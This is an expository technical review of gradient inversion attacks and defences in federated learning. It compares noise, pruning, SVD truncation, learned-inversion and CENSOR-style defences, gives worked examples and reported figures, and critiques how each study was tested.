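The bound suggests that a client should not add the same noise to every entry. For independent Gaussian noise with variance $v_i$ on entry $i$, the attacker's information is $\sum_i s_i^2/v_i$, where $s_i$ measures how strongly that gradient entry responds to changes in the input. Chen and colleagues measure the harm to training by how much the noise makes the loss vary after one small step, which is approximately proportional to $\sum_i g_i^2v_i$. For a fixed amount of harm, the attacker gets the least information when

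$$v_i\ \propto\ \frac{s_i}{|g_i|}.$$

Entries that respond strongly to the image but contribute little to training should get the most noise.

For example, suppose entry A has a sensitivity of 4 and a size of 1, and entry B has a sensitivity of 1 and a size of 2. If both variances are 1, the harm is 5 and the attacker's information is 17. The rule gives A eight times the variance of B. With variances of 3.33 for A and 0.42 for B, the harm is still 5, but the attacker's information falls to 7.2.

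They derive a similar rule for pruning, but it appears to be printed the wrong way round. It prunes the entries with the smallest values of $s_i^2/g_i^2$, which in this example would be B. Pruning A removes 16 times as much information as pruning B and loses a quarter as much training progress.

When the noise is unequal, the attacker can again choose how to weight the gradient's entries, and one who knows the variances can rely less on the noisier ones. The bound covers this attacker, but Chen and colleagues didn't test their defence against one. They used the attack of Geiping and colleagues, which they chose because it treats all parameters equally. On MNIST, the uneven noise gave about the same protection as DP-SGD at the same total scale, and the model learned faster.

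The experiments also use a version of the rule that takes less computation, in which the client sets the variances from its own image. The variances then also carry information about the image, which the formula for the attacker's information leaves out. In the variant of DP-SGD used in the experiments, the client clips each entry separately and adds no noise to the clipped entries. This loses differential privacy, because a value exactly at the threshold reveals that the entry was clipped. An entry below the threshold gets noise, so it would almost never land exactly there.

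### Comparing two kinds of noise

A defender needs a common measure to choose between types of noise. Biswas and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with von Mises-Fisher noise, which randomly changes the gradient's direction but preserves its length. They converted both to the same scale of $\varepsilon$ and trained a small fully connected network on shrunken MNIST images and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

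Without noise, the network classified 93.99% of MNIST digits correctly. At $\varepsilon=0.49$, it classified 86.56% correctly with Gaussian noise and 32.97% with von Mises-Fisher noise. But von Mises-Fisher noise gave more protection against Geiping and colleagues' attack at every $\varepsilon$ tested, up to 173. It also gave more protection when the two kinds of noise were tuned to give equal accuracy. The value of $\varepsilon$ therefore didn't indicate which noise would better prevent reconstruction.

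Bayes' capacity is the highest probability density that any secret gives to an observation, integrated over all possible observations. If the secret is a number between −1 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the capacity is about 1.8. Seeing the noisy number can then multiply an attacker's chance of guessing the secret by at most about 1.8, whatever the prior. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the maximum factor is about 9.

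Biswas and colleagues calculate the capacity from the noise alone, as if a client's data could produce any gradient. Real images produce only some of the possible gradients, so the true leakage may be lower. Their ranking of the two kinds of noise also comes from comparing weak attacks. They attacked batches of 128 images, and the average SSIM on MNIST was only 0.23 even without noise.

### Attackers with better priors

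When every entry of the gradient is equally noisy, discarding entries can't help an attacker, but a more informative prior over images can. In the one-number example, the lowest possible error is 1 divided by the sum of the prior's information and the gradient's. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the gradient's information is $1/9$ and the error is 0.9. Discarding the gradient raises the error to 1. If the attacker keeps the gradient and has a prior with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error falls to 0.089.

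A defender who calculates the Cramér-Rao limit with the wrong prior can therefore badly overestimate the protection. Chen and colleagues note that the prior's term is close to zero if the prior is flat. In this example, leaving that term out gives a limit of 9, which is a hundred times the error of the attacker with the sharper prior.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, capture far more about what images look like than total variation does. The attack in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* uses a diffusion model trained on photographs of faces. At each step, the model predicts a clean image, and the attacker compares the gradient of that image with the observed gradient. The next step combines the model's output with a correction that reduces the mismatch.

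The tests used pictures of faces 256 pixels square and a convolutional network. These are the reconstruction qualities in decibels, with and without Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1) on every gradient entry:

| Attack | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 13.18 | 6.59 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 17.08 | 11.27 |
| Li and colleagues | 17.49 | 13.90 |
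| Gradient-guided diffusion | 41.12 | 14.98 |

Under noise, the two attacks with a pretrained image generator, the last two in the table, did better than the attacks without one. But noise cut the diffusion attack's lead over Geiping and colleagues' attack from 24 decibels to less than 4, and its lead over the attack with the older generator was only about 1 decibel. With less noise, the diffusion attack recovered much more, reaching 24.06 decibels at a variance of 0.001 and 28.03 at 0.0001.

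The diffusion attack's scores under noise somewhat overstate what a real attacker could achieve. Reconstructions improved at first, then got worse as the attack began to fit the noise. The published scores come from the best intermediate image, which the researchers found by comparing against the original. Without the original, a real attacker would have to guess when to stop. However, the correction's strength was fixed at the value that worked best on gradients without noise, so a version that relied more on the prior under noise might do better.

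The paper presents the attack as needing no knowledge of the kind of image the client has. It works on pictures other than faces, but less well. Without noise, the same network leaked faces at 41.12 decibels, pictures from the scene collection LSUN at 25.95 and ImageNet pictures at 27.39. Some of this gap is probably due to how well the prior fits each kind of image.

*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to clean up the images that another attack reconstructs. Gradient matching often produces an image that fits the gradient but looks unlike any real photograph, and the diffusion model moves it towards more probable images. To train the model, the attacker runs the other attack on public images and pairs each flawed reconstruction with its original. The main experiment used about 106,000 pairs.

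They tested the method on gradients without added noise, averaged over up to 256 ImageNet pictures. For the largest batches, cleaning up the images raised their quality from 12.35 to 14.78 decibels and lowered DreamSim, a measure of visual difference designed to agree with human judgement, from 0.60 to 0.44. The method also saves time, since the cleaned-up images scored 13.06 decibels after only 2,000 of the original attack's 25,000 steps.

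The attacker in these tests had training pictures from the same collection as the client's, which gave it an unusually good prior. The clean-up happens after the attack has finished, and its output is not compared with the gradient, so some of the restored detail may be plausible but wrong.

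## How defences fare against attackers who adapt

A better image prior helps against almost any defence, but attackers can often gain far more by changing the attack to suit the defence they face. *SVDefense* measured this gain on MNIST by attacking five defences twice, first with Geiping and colleagues' ordinary attack and then with a version adapted to each defence. Reconstruction quality is in decibels:

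| Defence | What the adapted attacker did | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning the smallest 90% of entries | Masked the same entries of the candidate gradient | 12.93 | 36.13 |
| Pruning the smallest 75% and largest 5% | Masked the same entries | 9.73 | 35.64 |
| Soteria | Masked the same entries | 10.81 | 38.74 |
| PRECODE | Estimated the hidden noise | 3.57 | 57.42 |
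| CENSOR | Waited until the client switched the defence off | 8.19 | 16.41 |

The three pruning defences all fail because the attacker can tell from the zeros which entries to leave out, and the remaining entries are exact. Masking out the zeroed entries worked less well on CIFAR-10, but still gave an average SSIM of 0.69 against ordinary pruning and 0.76 against two-sided pruning, compared with 0.84 for an undefended gradient.

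A stronger search can partly make up for not adapting to the defence. Ren and Zhang used no masking when they ran CI-Net, an attack that reconstructs images through a large generative network. When clients pruned 90% of the gradient on CIFAR-10, CI-Net reached an SSIM of 0.85, compared with 0.04 for Geiping and colleagues' attack. On chest X-rays, CI-Net scored 0.96 against Soteria, about the same as against no defence.

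### Altering every entry

*SVDefense* concludes that a defence should alter the whole gradient irreversibly. Its own defence does this with a singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's gradient matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each pattern is a column $u_i$ times a row $v_i^{\mathsf T}$, with size $\sigma_i$. The client sends only the largest patterns. Before the decomposition, it multiplies each output channel by the length of that channel's gradient, so truncation mostly preserves large entries.

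The truncation can change every entry and still leave something exact for an attacker to match. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

if the client keeps only the larger of its two patterns. All four entries have changed, but both columns still add up to 3. An attacker who compares only the column sums would find that the true image matches exactly.

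The same approach works for any matrix. The attacker can compare the two gradients along the directions $u_i$ that the client kept, and discard all other directions. The attacker also has to apply the channel weights, but the client sends these to the server. Since the weights are the lengths of the original channel gradients, they also give the attacker more exact values to match.

For a single image, the truncation doesn't alter the gradient of a fully connected layer. That gradient is one column times one row, so it consists of a single pattern, which the client keeps. The main experiments attack single images, so the gradient of their ResNet-18's last layer presumably went to the server unchanged.

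*SVDefense* doesn't test an attacker who compares gradients only along the directions the defence keeps. In its main comparison on CIFAR-10, it adapts the attacks on pruning, Soteria, PRECODE and CENSOR, but uses the ordinary attack on its own defence. That attack scored 12.53 decibels, compared with 23.88 without a defence. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a variance of about 0.06, so an attacker who always guessed one average colour would score about 12.

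The paper tests its defence against one adaptive attack, which trains a neural network to undo the defence. The attack raised the score to 14.34 decibels. The same kind of attack scored 15.90 against Gaussian noise and 17.64 against pFGD, a defence that removes some of the gradient's frequencies.

### Learning the likelihood from examples

The learned attack comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*. Their attacker doesn't need a formula for the likelihood, only the ability to run the defence:

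1. The server collects images similar to the client's.
2. It computes the gradient of each image on the current model and applies the defence.
3. It trains a neural network to predict the image from the defended gradient.
4. It feeds the client's gradient to the trained network.

If $T$ is the defence and $f$ is the network, training minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|f\big(T(\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_\theta(x,y))\big)-x\big\|^2 .$$

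With unlimited examples and a flexible enough network, the best $f$ is the Bayes-optimal attack for squared error. The network learns both the prior and the likelihood from the examples, and learns to rely less on noisy entries. In the earlier example with noise levels of 0.5 and 3, it would learn weights of about 0.78 and 0.02 without being given the noise levels.

Wu and colleagues compared their attack with Geiping and colleagues' and with an older attack that uses an image generator. These are the mean squared errors for single CIFAR-10 images on LeNet, where lower means more leakage:

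| Defence | Geiping and colleagues | Image generator | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sending only the sign of each entry | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.014 |
| Pruning 99% of entries | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.124 | 0.012 |

Geiping and colleagues' attack works by matching the defended gradient. Against every defence, it had a higher error than guessing an average colour without using the gradient. The learned attack had a far lower error than that guess in every case.

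Part of this advantage may arise because the other attacks were poorly tuned. Against the same amount of noise, the carefully tuned matching attacks of Balunović and colleagues reached 21 to 22 decibels on CIFAR-10, or an error of about 0.007. That is lower than the learned attack's error of 0.012, although the networks differ. A learned attack helps most when nobody has worked out a suitable matching loss.

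Results on text were similar. The learned attack recovered 54% to 64% of the tokens (words or parts of words) from the gradient of a BERT classifier, depending on the defence, while a matching attack recovered 2% to 8%. But in one test on a different language model, the matching attack recovered every token from the gradient's signs alone, while the learned attack recovered only 71%. The matching loss designed for the full gradient recovered 74%, and Wu and colleagues think the signs happened to produce a better loss.

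*SVDefense* objects that an attacker who already has data like the client's would have little reason to attack. But a server could have thousands of public chest X-rays and still want to see a particular patient's. The attack also doesn't need much data. With 5,000 images it did nearly as well as with 50,000, and with 500 it still had a lower error than the other two attacks had against the defences.

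The server's images have to resemble the client's. When the server had only pictures of other kinds of object, the error was very high, but including 250 pictures of the right kinds among about 25,000 was enough to beat the other attacks. Generating extra training images with realistic spatial frequencies also helped. With these, an attacker with no pictures of the right kinds had an error of 0.029 under noise and 0.045 under pruning, compared with 0.124 and 0.043 for the generator attack.

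The learned attack has practical limits too. The relationship between images and gradients changes whenever the model's parameters change, so the server would have to retrain or adjust its attack network for each round it attacks. Training that network took about an hour and a half for these small image models. Wu and colleagues tested batches of at most four images.

### How much of the gradient can be missing

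No fixed pruning rate is enough to prevent reconstruction. Pruning the largest entries can be an effective defence, but Gu and colleagues note that the work demonstrating this gave no theoretical support. In the test of two-sided pruning on CIFAR-10, clients removed 80% of the gradient, including the largest 5%, and the masked attack still succeeded. The ResNet-18 in that test has about 11 million parameters, so the attacker still had more than two million exact gradient values from which to recover 3,072 pixel values.

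An attacker with a good prior can partly reconstruct an image from a small fraction of the gradient. Wu and colleagues tested a LeNet with about 15,000 parameters, so pruning 99% of its gradient left only about 150 values. From these, the learned attack produced images with about half the error of guessing an average colour. The positions of the surviving entries also depend on the image, and these positions alone can carry up to about 1,200 bits of information.

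Encryption hides gradient values more thoroughly than pruning, because an attacker knows that a pruned entry was smaller than the surviving ones but learns nothing from an encrypted value. If clients encrypt only the largest entries, however, the choice of entries depends on the image, as with pruning, and an attacker who can see which entries are encrypted could use that information.

### No gradient entries to discard

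Automatic Transformation Search (ATS) alters the image and leaves the gradient calculation unchanged. It searches for sequences of roughly three to six image transformations that make reconstruction hard without harming accuracy. The client applies such a sequence $t$ to its image $x$ and sends the exact gradient computed on $t(x)$. Every entry of the gradient depends on the transformed image as usual, so no entries are cleaner than others for the attacker to keep.

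The attacker also doesn't need to adapt the matching loss. Balunović and colleagues ran Geiping and colleagues' ordinary attack on single CIFAR-10 images, using the network and transformations from the original ATS paper. They recovered high-quality images during the first 10 to 20 training steps. Quality began to fall after step 10, and by step 50 they could no longer recover the images reliably.

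When a defence transforms the training images, matching the gradient recovers the transformed image, and the attacker then has to work back to the original. *ARES* (2026), which attacks batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images, reports 86.8 decibels against such defences, but this score measures how closely its reconstructions match the transformed images rather than the originals. The attacker could probably undo most of a change that only affected the colours, but if the transformation cut off half the picture, the gradient contains nothing about the missing half.

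### Why early gradients leak most

ATS protected the images much better at step 50 than at step 10, although the defence hadn't changed. Balunović and colleagues explain that images are easier to reconstruct from the gradients of a randomly initialised network, and that ATS only works after training has changed how the gradients are distributed.

Gradients also shrink as the model learns. Backpropagation starts from the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. An untrained model with ten classes gives the correct one a probability of about 0.1, so the error is about 0.9. Once that probability reaches 0.99, the error is 0.01, and the gradient is roughly 90 times smaller if nothing else changes. Noise of a fixed size then hides the gradient much better. This may partly explain why scores under Gaussian noise fell from 21.86 to 17.94 decibels between steps 0 and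 500 in Balunović and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10.

The gradient's size can't explain the results for ATS, which adds no noise, because the attack uses cosine matching, which ignores size. A trained network may instead respond less to image details that don't matter for the label, so that changing them hardly changes the gradient. Balunović and colleagues don't test this explanation.

*CENSOR* found the same decline without any defence. It ran five attacks over the first five rounds of training, and most succeeded only in the first two or so. One generator-based attack kept producing sharp pictures, but they mostly showed a typical member of the right class. For six different bird photographs, it produced six similar birds that looked little like the originals.

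Later rounds can still leak data, however. In the tests of *SVDefense* on handwritten characters, attacks after the first five epochs reached 40.82 decibels, while an attack on an undefended gradient in the first round reached 36.88. The 40.82 figure is the best result from several epochs, so the comparison favours the later attacks. Balunović and colleagues recommend testing a defence throughout training, since a test on a finished model could miss most of the leakage.

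### CENSOR

The "Bayesian Sampling" in CENSOR's full title refers to how the client chooses the update it sends. The posterior describes which model parameters suit the client's data, not what an attacker should believe about the image.

1. The client computes the true gradient.
2. For each layer, it draws a random vector, removes the part that points along the true gradient, and rescales the rest to the true gradient's length.
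3. It repeats this 20 times and measures the training loss after a small step with each result.
4. It sends the one that gives the lowest loss.

The published pseudocode has a serious weakness. It starts with the true gradient as the "best" update and replaces it only if a random update brings the loss below its current value. If none of the 20 random updates does, the client sends the true gradient unprotected.

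This could happen often. A very small step at right angles to the gradient leaves the loss almost unchanged, and Ren and Zhang prove that such a step can never lower a convex loss. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so some random steps will help by chance. The weakness would also explain why attackers recovered recognisable images when the client tried only one or five random updates, but not when it tried 10 or 20. *CENSOR* instead attributes the difference to finding a better update, though it isn't clear why an update that is better for training would also hide the image better.

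Ren and Zhang found a different problem, an error in CENSOR's defence function that makes the sent gradient point partly along the true one. They add that training may fail once the error is corrected. *CENSOR* reports about 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with or without the defence, but *SVDefense* found that using it in every epoch lowered accuracy by 14% on CIFAR-10 and by 8% to 18% on three other datasets.

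Two tests have used attackers adapted to CENSOR, but neither attacker exploits how CENSOR constructs the update. One averages over simulated draws, which largely cancel each other out. The other, in *SVDefense*, waits until the client stops using the defence after five epochs, so that test shows the danger of switching CENSOR off but provides little evidence of how well it works while in use.

A more direct attack would use two facts about each layer. The true image's gradient has exactly the same length as the one the client sent, and is at right angles to it. This gives the attacker only two equations per layer, which are probably too few to reconstruct an image from scratch. But an attacker with a list of suspected images could check each one against these facts and would almost certainly find the right one. *CENSOR* warns that older defences are likely to fail against such an attacker,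 but doesn't test its own defence against one.

### Conditions that favour the attacker

Most of these tests are designed to make the attack easy. In its main experiments, *SVDefense* attacks one image after one local training step in the first round, and calls this setting ideal for the attacker. *CENSOR* also attacks single images on an untrained network. It runs each attack four times and reports the best result, which a real attacker couldn't identify without the original image.

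Even slightly larger batches make reconstruction harder. In *CENSOR*'s tests without a defence, the quality of one generator-based attack's ImageNet reconstructions fell from 21.36 decibels for single images to 16.33 for batches of four, although no two images in a batch had the same label. The learned attack's error on LeNet rose from 0.004 to 0.015 with the same increase in batch size.

Ren and Zhang use batches of 16, but replace ResNet-18's usual activations with sigmoids, which make the network easier to attack. With no defence, the CI-Net attack reached an SSIM of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 under these conditions, while four other attacks scored between 0.38 and 0.50. Whether a larger batch offers protection therefore depends heavily on the attack and the network.

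Some attacks on large batches also need a more powerful attacker than an honest-but-curious server. *ARES*, for example, has the server alter the model's convolutional weights to get past secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of many clients' updates.

Realistic conditions can help the attacker. Real clients often have far more examples of some classes than of others. *SVDefense* found that, in batches of ten MNIST digits, reconstruction improved as the classes became less balanced, possibly because the images in an unbalanced batch have more similar gradients.

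It is also realistic to assume that the attacker knows the defence. *SVDefense* suggests that attackers could obtain the details by deceiving clients, but whoever runs the training server would often know them already.

Huang and colleagues concluded in 2021 that combining defences could stop the best attacks of the time with little loss of accuracy. But such a combination may still fail against an attack designed to defeat it.

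### A defence from November 2026

NODE, Ren and Zhang's defence, adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient. Its main experiments still follow the older pattern of testing against standard attacks. They use five, including CI-Net and a diffusion-based one, but none adapted to NODE.

The defence did well against these attacks. With the cosine similarity between the true and sent gradients fixed at 0.2, CI-Net's SSIM on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.99 to 0.24, and accuracy from 91.21% to 90.30%. At a similarity of 0.1, SSIM was 0.08 and accuracy 89.31%.

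The noise hides less than these scores suggest. At a similarity of 0.2, it is 4.9 times as long as the gradient, but it is spread over about 11 million directions, so its typical size along any one direction chosen in advance is only about 0.15% of the gradient's length. An attacker could easily detect a change to part of an image that alters the gradient by 1% of its length, if they tested for that change. The standard attacks may therefore have failed because the search was too hard, even though the noisy gradient still contained most of the information.

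Ren and Zhang also state a theorem that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD with a suitable noise level. Their proof sets the clipping threshold in proportion to the length of the training gradient, which depends on the private data. DP-SGD's guarantee requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the private data, so the theorem doesn't rule out a successful adaptive attack.
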